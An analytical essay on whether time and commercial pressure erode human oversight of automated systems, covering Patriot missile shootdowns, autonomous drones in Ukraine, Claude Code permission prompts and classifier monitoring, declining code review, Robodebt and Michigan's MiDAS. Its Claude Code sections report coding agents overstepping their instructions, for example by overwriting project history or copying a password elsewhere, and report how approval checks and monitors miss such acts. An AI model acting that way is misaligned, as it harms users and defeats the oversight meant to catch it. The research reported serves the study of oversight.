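John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Safeguard was a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and a false shot mattered less than a missed warhead. Engineers adapted its automatic mode for Patriot, which works lower down, among friendly aircraft. In early tests, Patriot's software was unreliable in ambiguous situations, so the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode.

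In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. The Army came home confident, gave operators less training, staffed its crews with less experienced people, and taught them to trust the system. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would end badly, but his warning had no effect. The war had also shown that Patriot could fail. *Machine Failing* recounts that a timing error, which grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, let a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers had already written a fix but had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the system running for so long.

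In March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The system had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew fired in self-defence on its recommendation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Soon afterwards another battery locked its radar on an American F-16, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

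Commanders wanted a second check before each launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but with the system in automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire, and the first one did. The interceptor searched for the missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The officer had either not known the units' mode or forgotten it under pressure. The standby arrangement gave commanders formal oversight, but it depended on the officer remembering that readying a launcher would also let it fire.

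An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley attributes that finding to hindsight and thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can be reliably alert for that minute. But he thinks longer training on difficult cases would help, because drills taught crews to follow a procedure rather than question a track. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", even if the manual calls for human control.

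After the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The Air Force also took over the decision to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile could land before permission arrived. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added checks on launch decisions, rehearsed situations like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. It did not lengthen training much or keep people in the job long enough to become experts. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

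He does not want to abolish the automatic mode. A crew that insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed by dozens of missiles at once, and the delay would do more harm than the machine's errors. But Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, so an army that needed its speed against missiles accepted a higher risk to its own aircraft.

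### Do people defer more when rushed?

The Vincennes crew ignored accurate data, while the first Patriot crew followed a mistaken classification. Experiments can separate some of the causes of these errors, but the volunteers in them sit at a screen and are never in danger.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 558 people took part in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and let them reconsider. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. The brief exposure had made them unsure of their memory, which gave them a sensible reason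 to accept help. The experiments did not compare hurried participants with unhurried ones, so they show deference under uncertainty but cannot isolate the effect of haste.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues varied how much time people had to solve logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and which form served them best. A person's general tendency to over-rely on AI was also a key predictor of their behaviour. These findings don't fit a simple rule that haste makes everyone defer. Following advice without checking it can be the right choice when time is short, if the advice is usually good.

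*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment on who defers to AI, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave them in the group most prone to trusting AI too much, which would support Hawley's case for longer training. But Horowitz and Kahn surveyed members of the public and compared people who already differed in experience, so they can't show that training would change how much anyone trusts AI.

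In *The AI Commander Problem* (2022), James Johnson, a scholar of military technology, argues that fear, speed and missing information make senior officers more likely to accept a machine's confident recommendation, and less likely to argue with it as they might with a colleague. An AI system could then in effect direct a war although nobody had given it command. Many advocates of military AI hope that machines will make up for human weakness in battle while people keep meaningful control, but Johnson thinks they misunderstand the psychology.

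The Vincennes fits Johnson's argument poorly, because its officers believed a shouting colleague over a correct display. Ray Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan in 2009 involved no AI either. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to locate the enemy in the same place. Ramos ordered his men to fire, wounding two of his own Rangers. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

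In both cases, people under stress accepted the report that matched what they already feared. Johnson's warning therefore seems most convincing when a machine confirms what a commander expects, since she may ignore one that contradicts her. Ramos also expects autonomous weapons to work better in the sky than on a city street, because there is less to confuse them. That may be true over open ocean, but Patriot's record shows how confusing a busy airspace can be.

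### How drones learned to finish an attack

In Ukraine, the problem is often a lost radio link. Small attack drones usually send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio until they hit. Jamming breaks the link, often near the target, where the defender has placed the jammers. Both armies therefore adopted automatic terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a vehicle or position on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails.

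The pilot still chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the drone locks on. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second. If it locks on from 500 metres, the pilot gives up control for the last 20 seconds. If better software can hold a lock from two kilometres, that becomes 80 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. In both cases the pilot has chosen a specific target, but a drone that searches an area for any target of a certain type removes that choice too.

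Smith points out in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that this last technical step is small, since the earlier drones could already navigate by themselves and strike through jamming. Ukraine is also severely short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief reports that its frontline units are at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that its then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wanted drone operators off the battlefield altogether, with full autonomy as the ultimate aim.

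### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had already let drones find and attack targets without human control. Around mid-2024, he said, ten quadcopters flew to the front between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to an onboard "Terminator mode", after which nobody could watch or stop them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Operators who flew piloted drones over the area afterwards concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

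The claim is plausible but thinly supported. A man who sells drones made it at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and the government has not confirmed it. The drones sent back no video, so the deaths were inferred from what others saw later. The attack may not have been the first of its kind, since a UN panel had described a possible case in Libya in 2020, though without confirming any deaths.

According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones in these attacks cut their own communications link. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test's planners had chosen to allow this, and jamming did not force anyone out of the attacks. Ukraine officially forbids AI to make the final decision to target people, but officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with companies.

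The test was apparently never repeated. One academic whom New Scientist interviewed inferred that keeping people involved must have worked better, but secrecy or a shortage of suitable drones would also explain why no repeat is known. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, does require a person at the last step, at least for now.

### Three deaths at a petrol station

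On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A New York Times investigation in August described the attack as autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

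Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think no pilot was involved. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for a pilot's link. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but it is available through resale markets. The module was not encrypted, so experts could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code listing the objects it was meant to recognise. They believe operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and left it to find a propane tank.

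It seems well established that this type of drone can fly without a pilot. The drone probably also chose its own target on 6 July, but this is less certain. A pilot could not have steered a drone without an antenna, but it could still have been flying to a point that someone had chosen in advance. Nvidia confirmed from photographs what the hardware was, but this does not show what it was doing, and the same module has turned up in a Russian cruise missile. The list of target types is the best evidence that the drone chose its own target, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story. The Times photographed two other drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

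It is even less clear that the autonomous choice of target caused the deaths. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded beside it, before reaching a tank. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same building. A person had also already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who wants a treaty on such weapons, asks who intended these deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That describes the gap in responsibility well, but it understates how much the operators chose.

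Russia's use of these drones also looks less isolated than the Bakhmut test. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them over Zaporizhzhia since May and has sent them in waves. Fedorov says Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, where nobody has reported any deaths. But these are still trials in a war that uses drones by the million. Usually, a person picks the target and the software handles the final approach or gets the drone through jamming. Cost may slow the move to drones that select their own targets, since a minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars could nearly double the price of a $400 drone.

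### Choice, necessity and small steps

Necessity best explains automatic firing in missile defence, where a salvo leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. But the Army did not have to leave Patriot in automatic mode when few Iraqi missiles were coming and the sky was full of allied jets. Because the threat was so light, commanders could drop that mode within days after it killed people on their own side, so using it had been a choice.

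Ukraine's path to terminal guidance fits the idea of small steps better, though each step addressed a real problem and someone approved it. It was not drift in Vaughan's sense, because nobody had to mistake a warning for normal behaviour. Snook's practical drift may come later. Small Wars Journal warns that frontline commanders could come to treat removing human control as a practical necessity before any government has agreed to it. The Bakhmut test, if it happened as described, shows that an official ban can be broken in practice, but one mission does not establish a trend.

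Jamming is also a weaker excuse for the last step than for the earlier ones. Both armies fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, although it limits their range and can snag. Where a cable won't reach, a person can still choose the exact target before launch if it stays put, as a propane tank does. Someone could have marked a particular tank on a satellite photograph and checked what stood around it, including the building in the drone's path. That check needs no radio link and doesn't have to be done in seconds.

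## Does commercial speed reduce human review?

A company that uses AI to write software normally has time to check the work, unlike a military crew facing an incoming missile. So when a programmer approves a command without reading it, the hurry comes from an employer, a competitor or the programmer's own impatience. Coding agents are a good case for telling these causes apart, because their makers log approval requests and code repositories record who reviewed each change.

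### What 1,053 testers let through

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. They refused the planted dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from the totals.

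| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it stopped.

The classifier's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to plant the command. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because those who click without reading get through more of them.

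The study has larger limits, since Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People might also do better with only a handful of requests, each described in plain words, but asking them to set rules in advance may not help. In another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, the participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than asking them to approve each action or letting a model handle some actions.

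In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Usually it had identified the dangerous action but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

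### The prompts users had already switched off

Many users had stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic changed anything. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point used that bypass or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Almost half had written a rule letting some of these commands run without approval. Many of these rules exempted nearly everything, such as those that allowed any command run through the Python language.

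Users approve 97% of the prompts they see but reject 39% of Claude's plans, perhaps partly because a plan is written in ordinary language, while a command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide.

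Anthropic made the classifier Claude Code's default on 14 August and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. The classifier lets routine actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

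Removing human approval could still make users safer, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous commands, spread evenly across sessions. Under the old default, 25 would run unchecked, and users as careless as the testers would stop about 10 of the other 75. If the classifier took over only those 75 checks, it would stop about 67. Users who read every prompt carefully would benefit much less from the change, and might even be less safe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

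Anthropic's evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. If people kept manual approval for their riskiest work, more of those sessions would contain serious harm even if the two checks were equally good.

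Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor the new default, because it sells the agent's work and benefits when the agent keeps working. It reports that business users who adopted the default submit about 25% more code changes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

The customers Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic talk mostly about speed and tedium. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," says Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once. Nuro had decided that skipping all permissions was too dangerous, so Zhou had begun building his own automatic check. He still reviews each comment the agent drafts on a colleague's code before it goes out. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, approves every step by hand when working on live systems, and neither engineer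 mentions a competitor.

### Lost oversight or supervision by exception

Experienced users approve less but interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user instruction and the agent's next stop.)

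Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the AI. New users check each action in advance, whereas experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees, citing Anthropic's data. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that experienced users grant agents far more freedom without intervening much more often.

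Some of the rise in interruptions may just replace refusals. A user who approves each command can refuse it at the prompt, but one who has switched prompts off has to interrupt. If users interrupted 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions without it, doubling the share of unprompted sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody became more watchful. Such a wide gap between the two kinds of session seems unlikely, so experienced users probably do interrupt somewhat more. They are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic counted only accounts opened since mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

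The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were usefully steering the work, but that is different from catching a dangerous command. A deletion can finish in under a second, and someone with four sessions open may not be looking at the right one. However, Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface are irreversible, so a late correction will often be good enough.

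*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, casts more doubt on the optimistic reading. It found that 57% watch their agent's output and intervene when needed, but 64% often approve at least one of seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully, yet they used no more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

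About half of these developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, but 61% of that group still often approved some actions with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of the other developers. Reading the code won't reveal that an agent copied a password to another server while working. These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar command quickly can be sensible. Still, if developers were replacing approval with better supervision, those who delegated most should have had more safeguards than the rest.

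### Twice the code, no more reverts

The best evidence of what happens when an employer demands speed comes from one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The firm measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

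| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The firm met its target, and the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. This is the strongest evidence that a company can cut human review without an obvious loss of quality.

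People at the firm were reviewing more changes than before. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. For every 100 changes the firm had handled before, it now handled 310. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

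Reverts are a crude measure of quality, however. They catch changes that visibly break something, but not undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may also take longer to notice. He and colleagues express similar reservations and say they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The firm was also an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

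The mandate didn't call for less review. Output barely changed on the day of the announcement and rose as individual developers used AI more. Human review then fell behind the volume of changes, and the firm filled the gap with automated reviewers. The chief technology officer had chosen merged pull requests as the measure of success, and that count doesn't show whether anyone read the changes. Managers who had also set a target for careful human review would have foreseen the shortfall.

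In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found a similar pattern in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and 36% as many on changes made with AI. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. These figures suggest that the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly, but was spread over far more code. AI-written code may be wordier and need fewer comments per line, so the drop in scrutiny could be smaller than the drop in comments per line.

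### Cigna's claims and Uber's test cars

In two older cases, a company decided to use less human attention, and someone outside the company suffered the consequences. Neither case involved a modern AI agent, but the effects of both have had years to emerge.

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches. The reporting gives little sign that rivals forced Cigna to do this. Cigna wanted to save money, and estimated in one internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal. Competition may have helped the practice spread, since insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed throughout the industry. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2024 the state passed a law requiring a doctor or other qualified professional to consider the patient's own history before an insurer can deny care on medical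 grounds.

In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew in each of its self-driving test cars from two people to one. According to The New York Times, the company was far behind its competitor Waymo and hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Uber said the second person had only handled data, with no safety role, but some employees had warned managers that people driving alone would find it harder to stay alert. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

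The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber because managers could check camera footage of their drivers but rarely did, and it said that removing the second person from the car had made this weak supervision worse. Nobody can know whether a second person would have saved Herzberg, but a driver would find it hard to watch a phone for long beside a colleague whose job was to test the car.

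Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, so the cut to one person was reversible, although Uber reversed it only after a death. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Cigna's wrongful denials were much less visible than that death, and most of the patients would never have known to complain.

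### Competition, habit or convenience

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, even though they weren't competing with anyone. If the decline is real, habit alone can produce it. Competition could still matter earlier, by determining how many prompts a programmer faces in a day and whether the employer pays anyone else to check the commands.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares reviews of pull requests written by AI agents with reviews of those written by people. As reviewers gained experience with the agents' pull requests, they approved more of them and commented less, while approval of human-written ones fell. A general rush to ship code should have made reviewers more lenient with both, so the difference suggests a cause specific to reviewing agents' work. Reviewers could have fallen into a habit of approving it, or the agents could have improved.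 The paper treats the fall in comments as a hint of habit, but a reviewer who rightly expects fewer mistakes would also comment less. Normalization of deviance presents the same difficulty, since relaxing after a run of good results is sometimes correct.

Developers mention both habit and time pressure. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the practitioners asked about permission prompts said they had become less careful over time. One described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." But 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, the opposite of what you would expect if commercial pressure were the main cause. Work code usually matters more, though, which could hide the pressure's effect.

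In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The correlation was only 0.21, so one answer accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. It also doesn't show whether the pressure led to the approvals, since developers who have lost track of their code may feel left behind for that reason.

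We might expect a stronger effect at AI companies, since few industries are more competitive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He describes researchers losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. That sounds more like dependence than a deliberate response to rivals, although competition may be why nobody slows down to fix it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test whether a lab's staff understand the work they approve. They see a risk that competition would lead labs to weaken these audits, but think it also pushes labs to be safer.

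Convenience can also reduce review without habit or competition. A programmer who switches off prompts on the first day hasn't had time to form a habit, and a hobbyist who does so has no competitor. The Claude Code sessions with prompts bypassed probably include many such people. Cost-cutting can also be mistaken for competitive pressure, since a monopolist would like to save on reviewers too. The contracting paradox implies that any employer, with or without rivals, finds it less attractive to pay people to stay alert as the agent's errors become rarer.

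An experiment could separate much of the effect of habit from that of competition and convenience. A researcher would randomly assign programmers to sessions with few or many approval prompts, offer half of each group a bonus for finishing before another team, and plant one dangerous command at a random point in every session. Habit would be the cause if people caught fewer of these commands after many prompts, with or without the bonus, and competition would be the cause if the bonus lowered the catch rate from the first prompt. To measure convenience, the researcher could let some participants with no bonus turn the prompts off at the start and count how many did.

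Laboratory bonuses don't reproduce the fear of losing a market well, so the remaining evidence would have to come from the records of real companies. Data from He and colleagues could show whether written comments also became rarer among reviewers whose own load had not grown. If they did, overload can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic could compare bypass rates on company and hobby accounts for similar tasks, and check whether a company's rate jumps in the weeks after a direct competitor launches a product. It would need sessions from before 14 August 2026, because many users have since stopped approving commands, though they didn't choose to stop.

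## Do political deadlines remove officials from automated decisions?

When a government stops checking its software's decisions to save money, the mistakes harm people who depend on its payments, whereas programmers who stop reading their agent's commands mostly risk their own work or their employer's. Governments also leave better evidence than companies do, because budgets, legal advice and lawsuits record the choice to stop checking. Two of the best-documented cases, in Australia and Michigan, involved software that followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

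### A year's checks every week

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. Officials had long compared what recipients declared with what employers told the tax office. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that they used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read each file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to supply more specific pay records.

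Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole financial year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. The software divides her $26,000 by 26 and calculates that she had $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work.

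The government expected its 2015 budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. It planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The Commission found that the savings depended on reducing, and preferably eliminating, human involvement by the department. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

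In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had once reviewed that many files in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the earlier pilots, in which only about 40% of people had contacted the department. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

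### Five years of warnings

Officials knew about the legal problem before the robodebt scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that in November 2014 David Mason, a policy official in the social services department, called the proposal "flawed" because averaging was not consistent with the law. Jason Ryman, who worked in the separate department that designed the scheme, shared a colleague's worry that nobody had tested the idea with lawyers or outsiders, but he felt time pressure to push it forward.

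A memo of 12 February 2015 told ministers that the law would have to change. By 3 March the draft budget proposal said no new law was needed and didn't mention averaging. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, less than six weeks after the memo.

The budget timetable helps explain the speed, but not the false statement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that one senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal. It also concludes that in 2017 another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The investigation cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the plan.

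The Ombudsman's inquiry ended up protecting the scheme. The department had paused the online system in January 2017 after news reports of plainly wrong debts. In April the Ombudsman, who had not been told the truth, reported that the system met the legal requirements. The department restarted the system, and ministers cited his report whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

Several tribunal members set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, and officials never asked for a final version.

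Two recipients brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In September the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and on 19 November a minister announced that the department would stop relying on it. The court made a declaration to the same effect when the second case settled. The Royal Commission found that the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The government had also hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries because the online system worked so badly. Removing officials from the process had therefore saved much less labour than the budget assumed.

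### What Michigan found when it checked

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. State law allowed penalties of 400%. According to Government Technology, MiDAS operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the system was meant to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and increase revenue, so the pressure was financial, and there is little sign of a particular deadline.

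The state later re-examined its decisions from this period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| | Computer alone | Investigator involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

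(The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from a first batch of about 22,000 computer-only cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

Few comparisons of decisions with and without a person are this good, because the same software raised all the cases in the same state over the same 22 months. One agency later judged them all, whereas most employers never find out how many of their reviewers' decisions were wrong. Both groups are also too large for chance to explain the gap.

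But nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. A claimant who answers a letter can supply a missing fact, which may matter more than the investigator's judgement.

The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Investigators may therefore have done much better than the table suggests. Suppose the computer makes 1,000 accusations, of which 850 are false, and investigators uphold all 150 sound ones. If 44% of the accusations they uphold are false, they uphold about 118 false ones and stop the other 732, or 86%. But the state's figures are also consistent with investigators having cleared nobody, in which case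 they stopped no errors and the whole gap in error rates arose because the computer had sent them stronger cases.

Investigators also worked under a bad rule, which told them to accept averaged wages as evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency spread a worker's quarterly wages over every week of the quarter, much as Robodebt spread annual income over fortnights. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's averaging. In an interim count of staff-involved cases, reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72% of the reversals to averaging. All other reasons together accounted for reversals in only 13% of the cases reviewed by then. Reading each file more carefully would have helped little while the rule was in place.

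Some claimants whose cases were reversed may still have owed money. The state reversed averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain. It also said that in most reversals people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. That explanation suits the agency, but even if it is right, the agency had falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Its count of staff-involved cases fell from about 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August, and the announcement gave no reason for the change.

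Human involvement probably prevented some false accusations in Michigan, but nobody knows how many. When an investigator was involved, 44% of decisions were still reversed, which gives some support to the view that human approval was weak to begin with.

### Thirty days for 76,000 contracts

In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used large language models to review contracts, a job that fixed rules could hardly have done. An executive order in February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000 contracts. Spending an hour on each would have taken more than 300 people working eight hours a day for all 30 days.

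ProPublica (2025) obtained the code that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote for the task. Lavingia, who had no experience in health care or government, started on 17 March, when less than two weeks of the 30 days could have been left, and finished a first version the next day. It prompted a model to judge, from roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, whether the VA could do without the service. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them.

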